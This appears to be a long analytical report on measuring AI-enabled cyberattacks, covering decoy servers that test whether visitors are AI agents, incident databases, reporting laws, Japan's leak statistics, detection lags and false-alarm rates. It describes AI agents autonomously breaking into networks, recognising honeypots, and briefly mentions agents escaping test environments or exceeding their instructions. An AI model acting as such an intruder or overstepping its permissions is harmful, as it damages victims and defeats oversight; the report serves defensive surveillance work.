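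A server left open on the internet mostly attracts people who will attack anything, since a spy who wants one ministry's email has no reason to visit it. Reworr and Volkov also note that their decoy can only catch autonomous agents, so it misses a person who uses AI to find flaws or write malware and then attacks by hand. The study of Anthropic's banned accounts suggests that this kind of preparation is much more common than live intrusion. *Honeyval* has a different bias because its agents each had a specific goal. Vero and colleagues warn that their results don't extend to large, untargeted attacks, the kind most exposed decoys receive.

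Some flagged visitors are probably researchers. Palisade published its method and results, which gave others a reason to test whether the method would catch their own agents. The draft definition counts these visits as cases because it doesn't require malice. But a government would learn little about criminals from a rise in cases caused by researchers, so each record should include whatever is known about the visitor's purpose.

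### Fixed sites

Counts from different decoys are hard to compare, and so are counts over time from one decoy that its owner keeps improving. One approach, taken from sentinel surveillance, is to choose a set of decoys and keep their addresses, services and tests the same for at least a year. When a test has to change, the old and new versions should run side by side for a few months to show how much of any difference comes from the new test. A few decoys without any test would show whether planted text was driving visitors away.

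Staged attacks are easier to run against decoys than against volunteer organisations, because the agency owns the decoys. It could repeat the attacks every month with a standard set of AI agents, adding new models as they come out. Suppose the decoys flag nine of ten staged visits in January but only four of ten in June. If real detections also fell over those months, the cause could easily be that the decoys had become worse at detecting AI agents, and the agency would know not to report the fall as a drop in attacks.

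Attackers can learn to recognise a decoy that never changes. Pasquini and colleagues cite an experiment in which Rouxii, an AI testing agent, correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its instructions included specific clues, and in 19% without them. The agency could therefore run a second group of decoys that changes regularly. Cisco Talos has shown that this can take little effort. It used a short written instruction to make ChatGPT imitate a junior programmer's computer, and another to make it imitate a smart fridge. If the changing decoys began to catch many more agents than the fixed ones, attackers would probably have learned to avoid the fixed ones.

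### Decoys inside real networks

A decoy has to be where attackers go if it is to detect those who target a specific organization. A hospital can put a fake file server next to its real ones or leave a fake password in its code, and an intruder already inside may open the server or try the password. The operator of ARTEX-Harvester, who searched private code for secrets, might well have tried such a password.

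*We asked an AI to attack an Active Directory lab* (Schoenhentz, 2026) reports a small test in which an autonomous agent attacked a laboratory copy of a company network. The network contained a decoy made by Trapster, the company that published the test. The agent's first scan touched the decoy, and a firewall automatically blocked the agent's address. An internal decoy raises the alarm when it is touched, so it still works if the agent recognises it afterwards. In *Honeyval*, an agent recognised Trapster's imitation web services at least 97% of the time. The decoy in the laboratory test would also have caught a person who scanned the network in the same way, but it would have missed an agent that used a stolen password to go straight to the data.

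Blocking the intruder at once protects the victim but leaves no time to find out whether it was an AI agent. An organisation could instead divert the intruder to a second decoy with one of the tests built into its paperwork. This is riskier, so most companies would reasonably prefer to block. A surveillance agency might have to pay some of them to divert intruders, or accept that it will never learn whether AI was involved in most alarms from inside networks.

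Internal decoys would also make the data more representative, if the agency chose the host organisations well. It could draw hospitals, schools and small firms in several countries by lot, rather than rely on one security company's customers. It could then report the number of AI-enabled intrusions per thousand organisations per year, which would not rise just because a password-guessing bot made more attempts. The panel would have to be large. If 2% of organisations suffered such an intrusion each year and half of those intruders touched a decoy, a panel of 500 would record about five a year, even if investigators recognised the AI every time. Each host would also need a list of its own scanners and AI agents, since these would sometimes touch a decoy by accident.

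## What do incident databases and mandatory reports add?

An incident database collects published accounts of attacks. Its editor needs no access to decoy servers or AI companies' logs, and can cover every country and every AI model. But an attack is included only if someone noticed it, recognised that AI was used and published an account. Reporting laws can require victims to tell a government what happened, but victims may still not recognise that AI was used.

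### From attack to entry

An incident database can make a case look more widely confirmed than it is, because it may list many articles about a single disclosure. Anthropic disclosed the GTG-1002 espionage campaign in November 2025, two months after the attacks, without naming the victims. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, files articles about this disclosure under one incident, including pieces from the New York Times, the Guardian and several security news sites.

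Two other databases also include the case. The AI incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) lists it as *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025). That entry is dated 13 November, the day of the disclosure, while MITRE dates the campaign to September. A monthly chart of attacks would therefore show the campaign in September or November, depending on which database it used. All three databases record about 30 attacks as one entry.

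Cases also drop out at each of the four steps from noticing an intrusion to reporting it, and a database adds a fifth step, since its editor has to find the report. If each step lost half the cases, about 3% of attacks would end up in the database. The real losses are unknown and probably differ between attacks. A major attack on a well-known company is much more likely to be recorded than a failed attempt on a dental practice.

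### AI Hacking Incidents

The most useful public list for this subject is *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a site built by the security writer Daniel Miessler. It held 289 entries on 17 November 2026. Each entry covers one operation that an AI company, security firm, government or news outlet has described and that is stated or credibly suspected to have used AI.

| Year | Entries | Entries in which AI carried out attack work |
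|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 (16%) |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 (45%) |

Miessler grades the evidence for each entry. In the 146 "confirmed" entries, the AI company, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that the attacker used AI and has evidence, such as recovered prompts or malware that calls a language model. In the 110 "strong" entries, a credible security firm or agency infers AI use from what the attacker left behind, such as code that looks machine-written. In the 33 "suspected" entries, the evidence is thin or second-hand, or rests on the attacker's own claim.

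These grades don't match the three tiers of the draft case definition. Malware that calls a language model can make an entry "confirmed" on Miessler's site, but such an attack counts only as probable under the draft until investigators find a record of the model's use in that attack. Miessler's grades also depend partly on who makes the claim, while the draft's tiers depend only on the kind of evidence. An analyst combining the list with other data would have to regrade each entry.

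An entry can also be marked "confirmed" without a second organisation having checked it. Of the 289 entries, 57 have two or more independent publishers, 201 have one, and 31 are known only through another incident database. At least 89 of the confirmed entries therefore lack a second independent publisher. This is often unavoidable because only the AI company has the logs, but it means that one company's error can enter the record unchecked.

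#### Fraud in an intrusion count

The site covers more than intrusions. All five entries for 2023 involve a faked face or voice, including one fake kidnapping. In 2024, the labels of 10 of the 27 entries mention a deepfake or a cloned voice. A caller who imitates a chief executive to get a password is attempting an intrusion, but one who does it to get a bank transfer is committing fraud without breaking into any computer, so the draft definition would leave that case out.

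Treating the list as a count of intrusions therefore overstates how many there were early on. If fraud has since become a smaller share of the list, intrusions have grown faster than the total. The column for AI carrying out attack work is a better guide to agents, because it excludes cases in which AI only imitated someone for a human fraudster.

A single disclosure can also change the yearly count. Five of the 27 entries for 2024 date from February, when OpenAI and Microsoft jointly disclosed that five state-linked groups had used ChatGPT. If the companies had waited until January 2025, the 2024 total would have been 22. Some of these groups had used ChatGPT mainly for research and scripting, so it isn't clear that each entry corresponds to an attempted intrusion.

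#### What the rise could mean

If entries kept accumulating at the pace seen up to mid-November, 2026 would end with about 200, two and a half times the total for 2025. Attacks probably increased, given what Google, Wiz and Britain's NCSC reported in the autumn. But security companies also began looking harder for AI, and journalists became keener to write about it. Miessler (2026), in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, says he built the site over "the last few weeks", so he must have gathered the entries for 2023 and 2024 long afterwards. Old reports are harder to find, which would make the early years look quieter than they were.

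The rise from 0 to 45% in the share of entries where AI did attack work looks more reliable, because a general increase in reporting would add entries of both kinds. But selective publishing may have inflated the share. By 2026 an attacker using a chatbot to polish an email was no longer news, so companies had less reason to publish such cases. The banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied were mostly used to prepare attacks, and a list made from published reports will tend to leave out that kind of use.

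Miessler warns on the site that its figures show "what got noticed and written up", and that he will have missed some cases and got others wrong. Anthropic's study of one company's users over one year covered 832 accounts, nearly three times the site's 289 entries for the whole world since 2023. An account isn't an attack, and some of those users may never have attacked anyone, but the comparison gives an idea of how much misuse never becomes a separate public case. The 8,427 exposed ARTEX consoles that The Hacker News reported can't be used to calculate a reporting rate, because they aren't a count of attacks either.

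Miessler's second site, an index of tools, partly fills that gap. It lists 154 open-source programs for running AI agents in attacks or security tests, and links each reported use to its source. Reports tie 14 of the tools to real attacks by 26 groups, and seven of those to confirmed breaches. Nobody has published evidence that criminals use the other 140. Criminals may ignore them, or investigators may not have recognised them.

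### How the other databases differ

The AI Incident Database has a much wider scope. It lists an AI agent's reported attempt to delete a Meta researcher's emails alongside Anthropic's accidental break-ins during safety tests and a suspected Chinese operation against the Taiwanese government. Two of Anthropic's accidents have 16 press reports each and the Taiwanese case has four, so the number of reports is a poor measure of how serious an attack was.

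Human editors maintain the AI Incident Database, and their summaries can preserve doubts that are lost when someone simply counts entries as AI attacks. In May 2026 someone flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with malicious uploads. RubyGems stopped accepting new users for four days and removed more than 500 packages. Researchers linked the campaign to OpenAI agents. According to the database entry, OpenAI confirmed the use of its platform but had not verified the claims about malicious uploads, and RubyGems could not confirm that AI had written the packages.

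The OECD's monitor draws on news articles, and AI writes its summaries. It labels an event an "incident" when AI has led to actual harm and a "hazard" when it plausibly could. A failed intrusion attempt is a case under the draft definition, but the OECD could label it only a hazard. The unit of counting also varies. OECD's *AI Models Enable Unprecedented Cyberattacks, Raising Global Security Concerns* (2026) combines several attacks in one entry. OECD's *AI Accelerates Cybersecurity Threats and Vulnerability Exploits* (2026) is a separate entry that describes a general trend and reports no actual harm.

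OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) gives conflicting accounts of whether AI enabled a data theft. According to its summary, the AI-driven attacks enabled the theft, but according to the explanation underneath, those attacks failed at the login stage and the same person then stole data by hand using conventional methods. Under the draft definition, the failed attempts count as AI-enabled attacks, but the successful ones count only if AI did part of the work, which the entry does not indicate. Someone who relied on the summary would wrongly credit the AI with the theft. The OECD warns that the entries do not represent its official views.

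MITRE's campaign entries are the most detailed but the least suitable for counting. Each entry lists the attacker's techniques, so MITRE needs a case that somebody has described thoroughly. It also normally adds campaigns only in the catalogue's periodic releases.

| Database | What gets an entry | Unit | When it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Hacking Incidents* | Attacks and frauds with stated or suspected AI use | One operation | After publication; Miessler aims to update daily |
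| AI Incident Database | Harm or near-harm involving any AI system | One event, with its press reports | After press coverage and human editing |
| OECD monitor | News of actual or plausible harm from AI | One story, sometimes covering several attacks | Soon after the news |
| MITRE campaigns | Intrusions known in technical detail | One campaign | With a later release of ATT&CK |

Totals vary greatly with how a database defines an incident. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, an index of security problems involving generative AI, has more than 7,000 entries, about 24 times as many as Miessler's list. Hackmageddon's *Rogue AI Agents* (2026) tracks agents that escaped their test environment, exceeded their instructions or acted without permission. It would not include a criminal's agent that did exactly what it was told, the kind most defenders worry about.

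The databases also draw on one another. MIT's tracker uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database, and 31 entries in Miessler's list have such a database as their only source. Agreement between these lists is therefore weak evidence, and the overlap makes it harder to estimate the number of unseen cases by comparing them.

### What the reporting laws ask

In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require operators of services such as power, water and hospitals to report serious incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They will have to report an incident within 72 hours of when they reasonably believe it occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure* (2026) estimates that the proposed rule would cover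 316,244 organisations, which would make these reports a far broader source than any security company's customer list.

The duty to report has been delayed repeatedly. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and missed a legal deadline to finish it in October 2025. A funding lapse then delayed public meetings until June 2026. Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) then reported a September target, which CISA also missed. The final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still pending on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA, and everyone else may do so voluntarily.

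CISA introduced a new reporting form on 9 November. It records whether an incident involved malware, deception of staff, hacking techniques or an insider, and describes the attacker's behaviour in ATT&CK's terms. CISA has not said whether it will use the form for CIRCIA. Mascellino mentions no question about AI on the form, but ATT&CK has an entry for attackers who obtain AI tools, which MITRE applies to GTG-1002, so a form built on the catalogue could in principle record AI use. However, attackers obtain their tools before they reach the victim, so the victim rarely sees this happen. Most victims would have to leave that entry blank whether or not the attacker had AI.

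In Europe, some laws require reports from organisations that suffer an attack, and others require them from companies that make software or AI models. Two American states also require reports from AI developers.

| Law | Who reports | Status in December 2026 | Does it ask about an attacker's AI use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU NIS2 Directive | Operators of essential and important services | In force through national laws | Not in the directive; countries design their own forms |
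| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected products | Reporting duties began in September 2026 | No |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Duty began in August 2025 | AI involvement is assumed, but only "serious incidents" count |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | In force since January 2026 | AI involvement is assumed, but the threshold is very high |
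| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Takes effect in January 2027 | As in California |

NIS2, the closest European equivalent to CIRCIA, requires an organisation to give an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month. The final report must describe the type of threat or the likely root cause, so a victim who knew about an AI agent could mention it, but nothing prompts an investigator to look for one.

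The AI laws generally set a high threshold of harm for reporting cyberattacks. *Position* (2024), a proposal for classifying AI security incidents, notes that the AI Act's reporting duty covers a broad range of events, including attacks that manipulate an AI system. But the harm must be serious, such as a death, a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure or major damage to property. California's law covers cyberattacks mainly through its definition of catastrophic risk, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

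Probably neither kind of law would have required anyone to report Claude's part in GTG-1002. The victims might have had to report an intrusion, but they could not have seen that Claude was involved. Anthropic could see this, but data theft from a handful of organisations falls well short of California's reporting threshold and may not meet Europe's. Developers of open-weight models have even less to report, because they don't see how people use their models. Requiring AI companies to report confirmed intrusions below the catastrophic level would close part of this gap, though not for open-weight models.

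### Japan's 830 reports

Japan shows what a compulsory count can achieve without any question about AI. Companies there must report certain leaks of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering them. In October 2026 the commission published early statistics on leaks caused by unauthorised access, *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), by the month in which it received each report:

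| Month in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Reports of leaks affecting over a million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 22 |

The commission received reports in October at five times September's daily rate and more than nine times April's. It received 2,094 reports between April and 16 October, compared with 1,256 in the whole previous financial year, according to *Double Trouble* (2026), an analysis by the website Nippon.com. No incident database could have shown this rise so quickly, because few of these companies would have published a technical account of how the attackers got in.

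The commission counts reports rather than attacks, so the ninefold rise in its figures doesn't show that attacks rose ninefold. When an attacker breaks into a supplier that holds data for other companies, the supplier and its clients may each report the same event. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes an attack on 13 November on KARTE, a service run by the company Plaid, which led to data breaches affecting about 2,200 companies. If each had filed a report, that one attack would have produced more reports than the commission received between April and mid-October. A shared event number on every report from the same breach would prevent much of this duplicate counting.

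Publicity may also have prompted some reports. On 7 October, in the middle of the surge, the commission publicly warned about large leaks. The warning could have led companies to check their systems and discover intrusions from months earlier. The surge also included 22 very large leaks, more than in the previous six months combined. Publicity is less likely to explain these, since a company that had lost a million people's data would probably have reported it anyway, but duplicate reports could still have inflated the count.

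The statistics are preliminary, and 197 of the October reports gave no number of people affected. The statistics also leave out government bodies, and banks, telecoms companies and others that report through their own ministries. A private survey described in *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* found only 237 data breaches in all of November. The survey and the commission evidently count different things, so this lower figure doesn't prove that attacks had fallen. The survey also found that cases at cloud services used by businesses rose from fewer than 10 a month until the summer to 52 in November, which fits the idea that attackers were targeting shared suppliers.

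#### Was it AI?

The commission's table has no column for AI use and does not describe how any attacker behaved, so none of the 830 reports would qualify even as a suspected AI-enabled attack based on the table alone. *Double Trouble* reports that many of the breaches "are thought to be" the work of people using AI tools. Japan's National Cybersecurity Office said in late October that attackers might have used AI to study targets and break in (ScanNetSecurity, *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ 標的調査や侵害にAI使用の可能性*, 2026). In November it said that several of the leaks seemed to stem from inadequate basic security (ITmedia, 2026). Both explanations could be true, since an AI agent can look for badly protected systems at many companies at once.

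The timing suggests that AI may have contributed to the jump in reports. ARTEX spread rapidly in October, and TrendAI found CyberStrikeAI agents testing Japanese organisations for weaknesses. But reports had been rising since July, when very few ARTEX consoles were online, and a flaw popular with attackers in one supplier's software could also have caused a sudden jump. Japan's count is most useful for helping investigators decide where and when to look.

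The commission could learn much more by adding a question about AI use to the follow-up report, which companies file after they have had time to investigate. Companies should be able to answer that nobody checked, that investigators checked and found none, that they suspect it, or that they found evidence, which they would then describe. Many would answer that nobody had checked, so the commission would need to pay for full investigations of a random sample. If investigators examined 50 of the October breaches and found evidence of AI in 15, the share across all 830 reports would probably lie between about 20% and 45%. The true share could be higher, because investigators would miss attackers who used AI only on their own machines.

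## How long does it take to notice, and to tell others?

Detection lag is the time from the start of an attack to a given step in recognising it, so one attack has several lags, and a source that is quick at one step can be very slow at another. In Japan, for example, the deadline for reporting a data leak runs from the day the company discovers it, when the intruder may already have been in its systems for months.

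### From attack to response

After an attack begins, somebody has to notice it, recognise that it used AI, tell the authorities or other likely targets, and tell the public. Defenders then have to change something in response. The order can vary. Anthropic noticed the GTG-1002 campaign and its use of AI at the same time, because it was looking at its own model's logs. An ordinary victim notices the damage first and may never look for AI.

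| Step | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the attack | Decoys inside a network, which raise an alarm at the first touch | Victims of espionage, who often take months |
| Someone recognises AI use | AI companies; decoys with a built-in test | Victims' investigators, who may never check |
| Authorities or other targets hear | AI companies that warn victims directly; victims with a legal deadline | Victims with no duty to report |
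| The public hears | Security companies, sometimes within two weeks | AI companies' collected reports; incident databases, which wait for others to publish |
| Defenders act | Software that cuts off an intruder automatically | Organisations that wait for a published warning |

Scans for ARTEX consoles don't fit this sequence. An operator normally sets up a console before attacking anyone, so a scan could in principle give advance warning. But the scanning companies had to know about ARTEX before they could look for its icon, and Censys didn't publish its count until 5 November, when attacks had been going on for weeks.

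### How long intruders go unnoticed

The best figures on how long it takes to notice an intrusion come from Mandiant, Google's investigations arm. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) is based on more than 500,000 hours of investigations from 2025. The median dwell time, the number of days an intruder spends in a network before anyone detects it, rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025. It was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who get hired under false identities. Some intruders who used a backdoor called BRICKSTORM stayed for nearly 400 days.

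Mandiant attributes the rise in the median to a group of intruders who hide in edge devices, such as routers and VPN equipment, which usually lack standard telemetry. The victim found the first evidence itself in 52% of the investigations, up from 43% in 2024, and heard from somebody else in the rest. A company that needs an outsider to tell it about an intruder will probably also need help working out whether the intruder used AI.

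A long dwell time can make it impossible to find out how an intruder got in. Kutscher describes 90 days as a standard period for keeping logs. The median dwell time for espionage was 122 days, so at least half of those intruders had got in more than 90 days before anyone noticed. A company with 90-day logs would have had no record of how they did it, including the commands of any AI agent that had found the way in.

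None of these figures measures the lag for AI-enabled attacks. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, so the figures mostly describe human intruders. AI agents might lower the median because they are noisy and therefore easier to notice. They might also lower it by stealing data within hours, so that the ransom demand arrives sooner. In that case, the median would fall without defenders getting any better at detection.

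### GTG-1002, autumn 2025

The first timeline is short, because almost everything in it comes from one company.

| Date in 2025 | Event | Days since detection |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-September | Anthropic notices suspicious activity | 0 |
| The following ten days | It bans accounts, notifies affected organisations "as appropriate" and works with the authorities | up to 10 |
| 13 November | It tells the public | about 59 |
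| 14 November | It corrects an error in the announcement | about 60 |

If the campaign began in September, as MITRE says, Anthropic noticed it within two weeks, which is fast for detecting espionage. Affected organisations could then have been warned privately within another ten days, about seven weeks before anyone else learned of the method.

### The wave of autumn 2026

The second timeline involves many attackers and observers, and its starting date is uncertain. ARTEX's developer released it in July 2026. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) dates its criminal use to "at least August". McCarthy and Ramati write that the activity Wiz observed began in late September, around when somebody started breaking into South Korean financial institutions.

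That campaign brought ARTEX to wide attention. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) dates the breaches to between late September and early October. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) came out on 7 October, roughly two weeks after the first breach, and the developer withdrew the code the next day.

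Two weeks later, in *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026), Microsoft blamed a group it calls Storm-0940 for an attack on ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers. By the following day Wiz had published its own findings. According to IntelFusions' *AI agent tied to China's Storm-0940 hits software vendors* (2026), Wiz had seen activity that overlapped with Storm-0940 and targeted the login systems of several software companies. Wiz must have been gathering its evidence before Microsoft published, so the timing of the two reports doesn't show that attacks had suddenly spread. Wiz published a second post the next week on the recurring signs of AI agents, and a third at the end of the month linking nine incidents at AI developer platforms.

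In November Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) added a criminal group that had begun using the tool in October. Governments then issued broader warnings, the latest of them the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026). (The FBI now writes "super intelligence" for AI, under an executive order.)

The table counts from 25 September, as a stand-in for "late September", so each interval could be off by several days.

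| Date in 2026 | Public statement | Days since 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October | CrowdStrike on the South Korean attacks | 12 |
| 21 October | Microsoft on ConnectWise | 26 |
| 22 October | Wiz's first post, as reported by IntelFusions | 27 |
| 30 October | Google on ARTEX and similar frameworks | 35 |
| 6 November | Microsoft on a second group | 42 |
| 13 November | FBI alert on ARTEX | 49 |
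| 16 November | Google on a "significant threshold" in agents' activity | 52 |
| 24 November | Britain's NCSC on a "marked rise" since September | 60 |
| 5 December | FBI warning on AI-enabled attacks in general | 71 |

Security companies went public well before governments did. CrowdStrike's report preceded the FBI's November alert by 37 days, and the alert relied partly on companies' work. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) notes that the alert cites Censys's count of exposed consoles. If the lags are measured from August instead, CrowdStrike's grows from 12 days to between 37 and 67, and the FBI's from 49 to between 74 and 104. The FBI's December warning says that AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure have been running since "at least October", but it refers readers to the November alert, which says August. The two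 statements may cover different sets of attacks.

Much less is known about private warnings in this wave. Wiz worked with Google's analysts on both of Google's reports, so those analysts probably had some of Wiz's evidence before the public did. In early December, CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure operators (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). CISA must have known of those cases before it announced them, so the authorities may have been a good deal faster than their public statements suggest.

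### Compared with a three-hour attack

The intruder in Anthropic's stolen-token case needed roughly three hours to take over a company's cloud environment. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*, reports that in several cases Storm-0940 gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. Mandiant's median of 14 days is 112 times as long as three hours.

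Human criminals have become faster too. Kutscher reports that the median time between one group breaking in and handing the access to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in, so a security team may have no time to deal with a minor alert before the hand-off.

Stopping a single attack depends only on how quickly the intruder is detected and cut off. Each step has to take minutes, or an hour at most. The FBI therefore recommends that organisations automate the first response, such as cancelling stolen credentials and isolating affected machines, and have staff review it afterwards. Recognising that the attacker used AI, telling the authorities and informing the public all happen too late to help that victim.

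A warning that comes too late for one target can still help the next, because a campaign usually lasts longer than any single intrusion. Storm-0940 had been breaking into organisations since September, and when Microsoft published its report in late October, the group was still trying to compromise hundreds more. A private warning within ten days, as in the GTG-1002 case, would have reached many of those targets in time. But ten days would not always be fast enough. Anthropic describes a criminal who broke into a software company and collected login tokens for more than 40 of its corporate customers in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

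How quickly a warning loses its usefulness also depends on what it contains. The FBI's December warning lists about a hundred internet addresses that attackers had used, and cautions that some may since have passed to innocent users. Addresses go out of date especially fast when an attacker changes them with almost every request, as the operator of ARTEX-Harvester did. A description of how agents behave, such as quickly reworking a failed request, stays useful longer. For some flaws, no warning can come early enough to allow a repair before attacks begin. Mandiant estimates that in 2025 attackers began exploiting new flaws an average of seven days before the software maker released a fix.

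A lag of several weeks is tolerable for spotting a trend as long as it stays the same from month to month, because changes in the lag can look like changes in the number of attacks.

### Why recent months look quiet

Analysts have had years to learn of attacks from 2024 but only weeks to learn of last month's. The latest months in a chart therefore show too few attacks, and their counts rise as late reports arrive.

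A rapid rise in reports may partly reflect earlier activity. Microsoft tied one group to ARTEX in October and described a second on 6 November. Less than three weeks later, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) named six. Some of the additional groups may have taken up the tool in November, but Microsoft may also have been catching up with earlier activity. Similarly, McCarthy and Ramati report that companies disclosed another 20 related incidents in the three weeks after Wiz's post about the first nine, but the attacks themselves may have happened before then. If all 20 had taken place in October, that month's total would have risen from 9 to 29 after the month was over.

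Epidemiologists have the same problem with late case reports, and a simple correction deals with much of it. The analyst looks at older attacks and works out what share of them had become public after one month, two months and so on, then divides:

**Estimated total = cases published so far ÷ share normally published by this point**

Suppose that 40% of cases are normally published within a month, and that 20 attacks from last month are public so far. The estimate is 20 ÷ 0.4, or 50. The table applies this to three months of invented figures, as an analyst might see them on 31 December:

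| Month of attack | Published so far | Share normally published by now | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | 45 | 90% | 50 |
| October | 35 | 70% | 50 |
| November | 20 | 40% | 50 |

The number of published cases falls by more than half in two months, but the estimates stay the same. The estimates are uncertain, though, and the most recent is the most uncertain. If 50 attacks took place in November and each had a 40% chance of being public by now, the published number could easily be anywhere between 13 and 27 by chance alone, which would put the estimate anywhere between 33 and 68. If no attacks are public yet, the formula gives zero whatever the true number is.

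#### When the correction fails

The correction assumes that people publish as quickly as before, which probably wasn't true in autumn 2026. Companies were competing to report on ARTEX, which would have shortened the delay. If 60% of cases now come out within a month, 20 published cases imply only 33 attacks. But McCarthy and Ramati say that requests for Wiz's incident responders have tripled and that the whole industry is overwhelmed. If overworked investigators publish only 25% of cases within a month, the same 20 cases imply 80 attacks. An analyst who doesn't know which effect is stronger can't tell whether attacks are rising or falling.

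A new kind of attack has no history to measure the delay from. ARTEX was only released in July, so nobody can know yet what share of ARTEX attacks becomes public within six months. Using just the cases known so far makes the delay look too short, because the slower ones are missing. Every October attack that was public by 5 December had taken at most about nine weeks to come out. Analysts should measure delays on attacks old enough that most of the late reports have arrived, and accept that newer attacks may behave differently.

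Publishing cases in batches also makes the delays uneven. Anthropic's September 2026 report covered operations it had disrupted since the previous December, so the oldest cases appeared at least eight months after they were disrupted, while the newest may have appeared within a few weeks. A database that relied on such reports would show almost nothing for months and then a sudden jump. The correction would work better if analysts treated each regular publisher separately and accounted for its usual schedule.

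At best, the formula estimates how many attacks will eventually become public, so it misses those that nobody ever reports. It also requires each attack's start date, and public databases often record only the date of disclosure. Each record should therefore give a date for every step or mark it "unknown". Analysts could then check their old estimates against later totals.

### Speed, certainty and reasons to wait

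Publishing early means publishing more mistakes. In its November alert, the FBI wrote that the attack on ConnectWise had "enabled access" to more than 2,250 tenants, the separate cloud environments of downstream customers. A copy of the alert in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), posted six days later, refers instead to "attempted sign-ins" to those tenants, so the FBI had apparently corrected it. Both versions describe AI-enabled attacks under the draft case definition, which includes attempts, but anyone who read the first as a count of successful breaches could have greatly overstated the damage.

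Waiting doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Anthropic took two months to publish its account of GTG-1002 and still had to correct it the next day. The announcement said the AI made thousands of requests per second, but it had made thousands in total, often several per second. A defender who had set an alarm to trigger at thousands of requests per second would have missed the attack.

CrowdStrike's report on South Korea suggests a better compromise. It named the tool while the attacker was still unidentified, which gave others information they could act on. The tiers of the case definition allow the same approach when counting cases. An agency could publish a case as suspected within days and upgrade or withdraw it later, as long as the earlier version stays visible so that readers can see how often the agency's first judgement was wrong.

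There are good reasons to hold some information back. A public announcement on the first day would have encouraged GTG-1002's operators to move to accounts that Anthropic hadn't found yet. Victims need time to remove the intruder and fix the vulnerability before other attackers learn of it, and a company negotiating with an extortionist may not want publicity. Describing a tool can also attract new users to it, as may have happened with ARTEX in October.

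Most of these reasons justify withholding names and technical details, at least for a while, but seldom the fact that attackers have a new method. The reasons also weaken once the victims are safe. Some of GTG-1002's victims may still have been cleaning up during the seven weeks before the public report, but a short notice without names could probably have come out much sooner.

A surveillance agency could warn likely targets privately within hours or days, using whatever evidence it had, and publish its counts separately on a fixed day each month. The fixed date would remove the temptation to hold back awkward figures. It would also keep the agency's own part of the delay steady, which the correction for late reports depends on.

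## How often would an alarm be right?

An agency that sends warnings within hours has to rely on alarms that nobody has had time to check. Most of those alarms may be false, even if the test behind them is very accurate. When attacks are rare, almost all the sessions tested are innocent, so even a small error rate can produce more false alarms than real ones. Statisticians call the failure to allow for this the base-rate fallacy, where the base rate is the share of all observed activity that is an attack.

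### Axelsson's argument

The best-known account of the problem in computer security is Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). It starts with a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the test flags about 100 healthy people for every sick one.

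Axelsson then imagines a small office network with a couple of dozen users. Each day it produces a million log records and suffers two attempted intrusions, which show up in ten records each. The base rate is therefore 20 records in a million. One security officer, who also has other work, investigates the alarms. Axelsson assumes this person will tolerate at most half of them being false. He considers even that generous, because studies of people who run power stations and paper mills suggest that most would already distrust an alarm that was wrong half the time.

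| False alarm rate | Share of intrusions detected | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100% | 66% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 70% | 58% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | about 2% |

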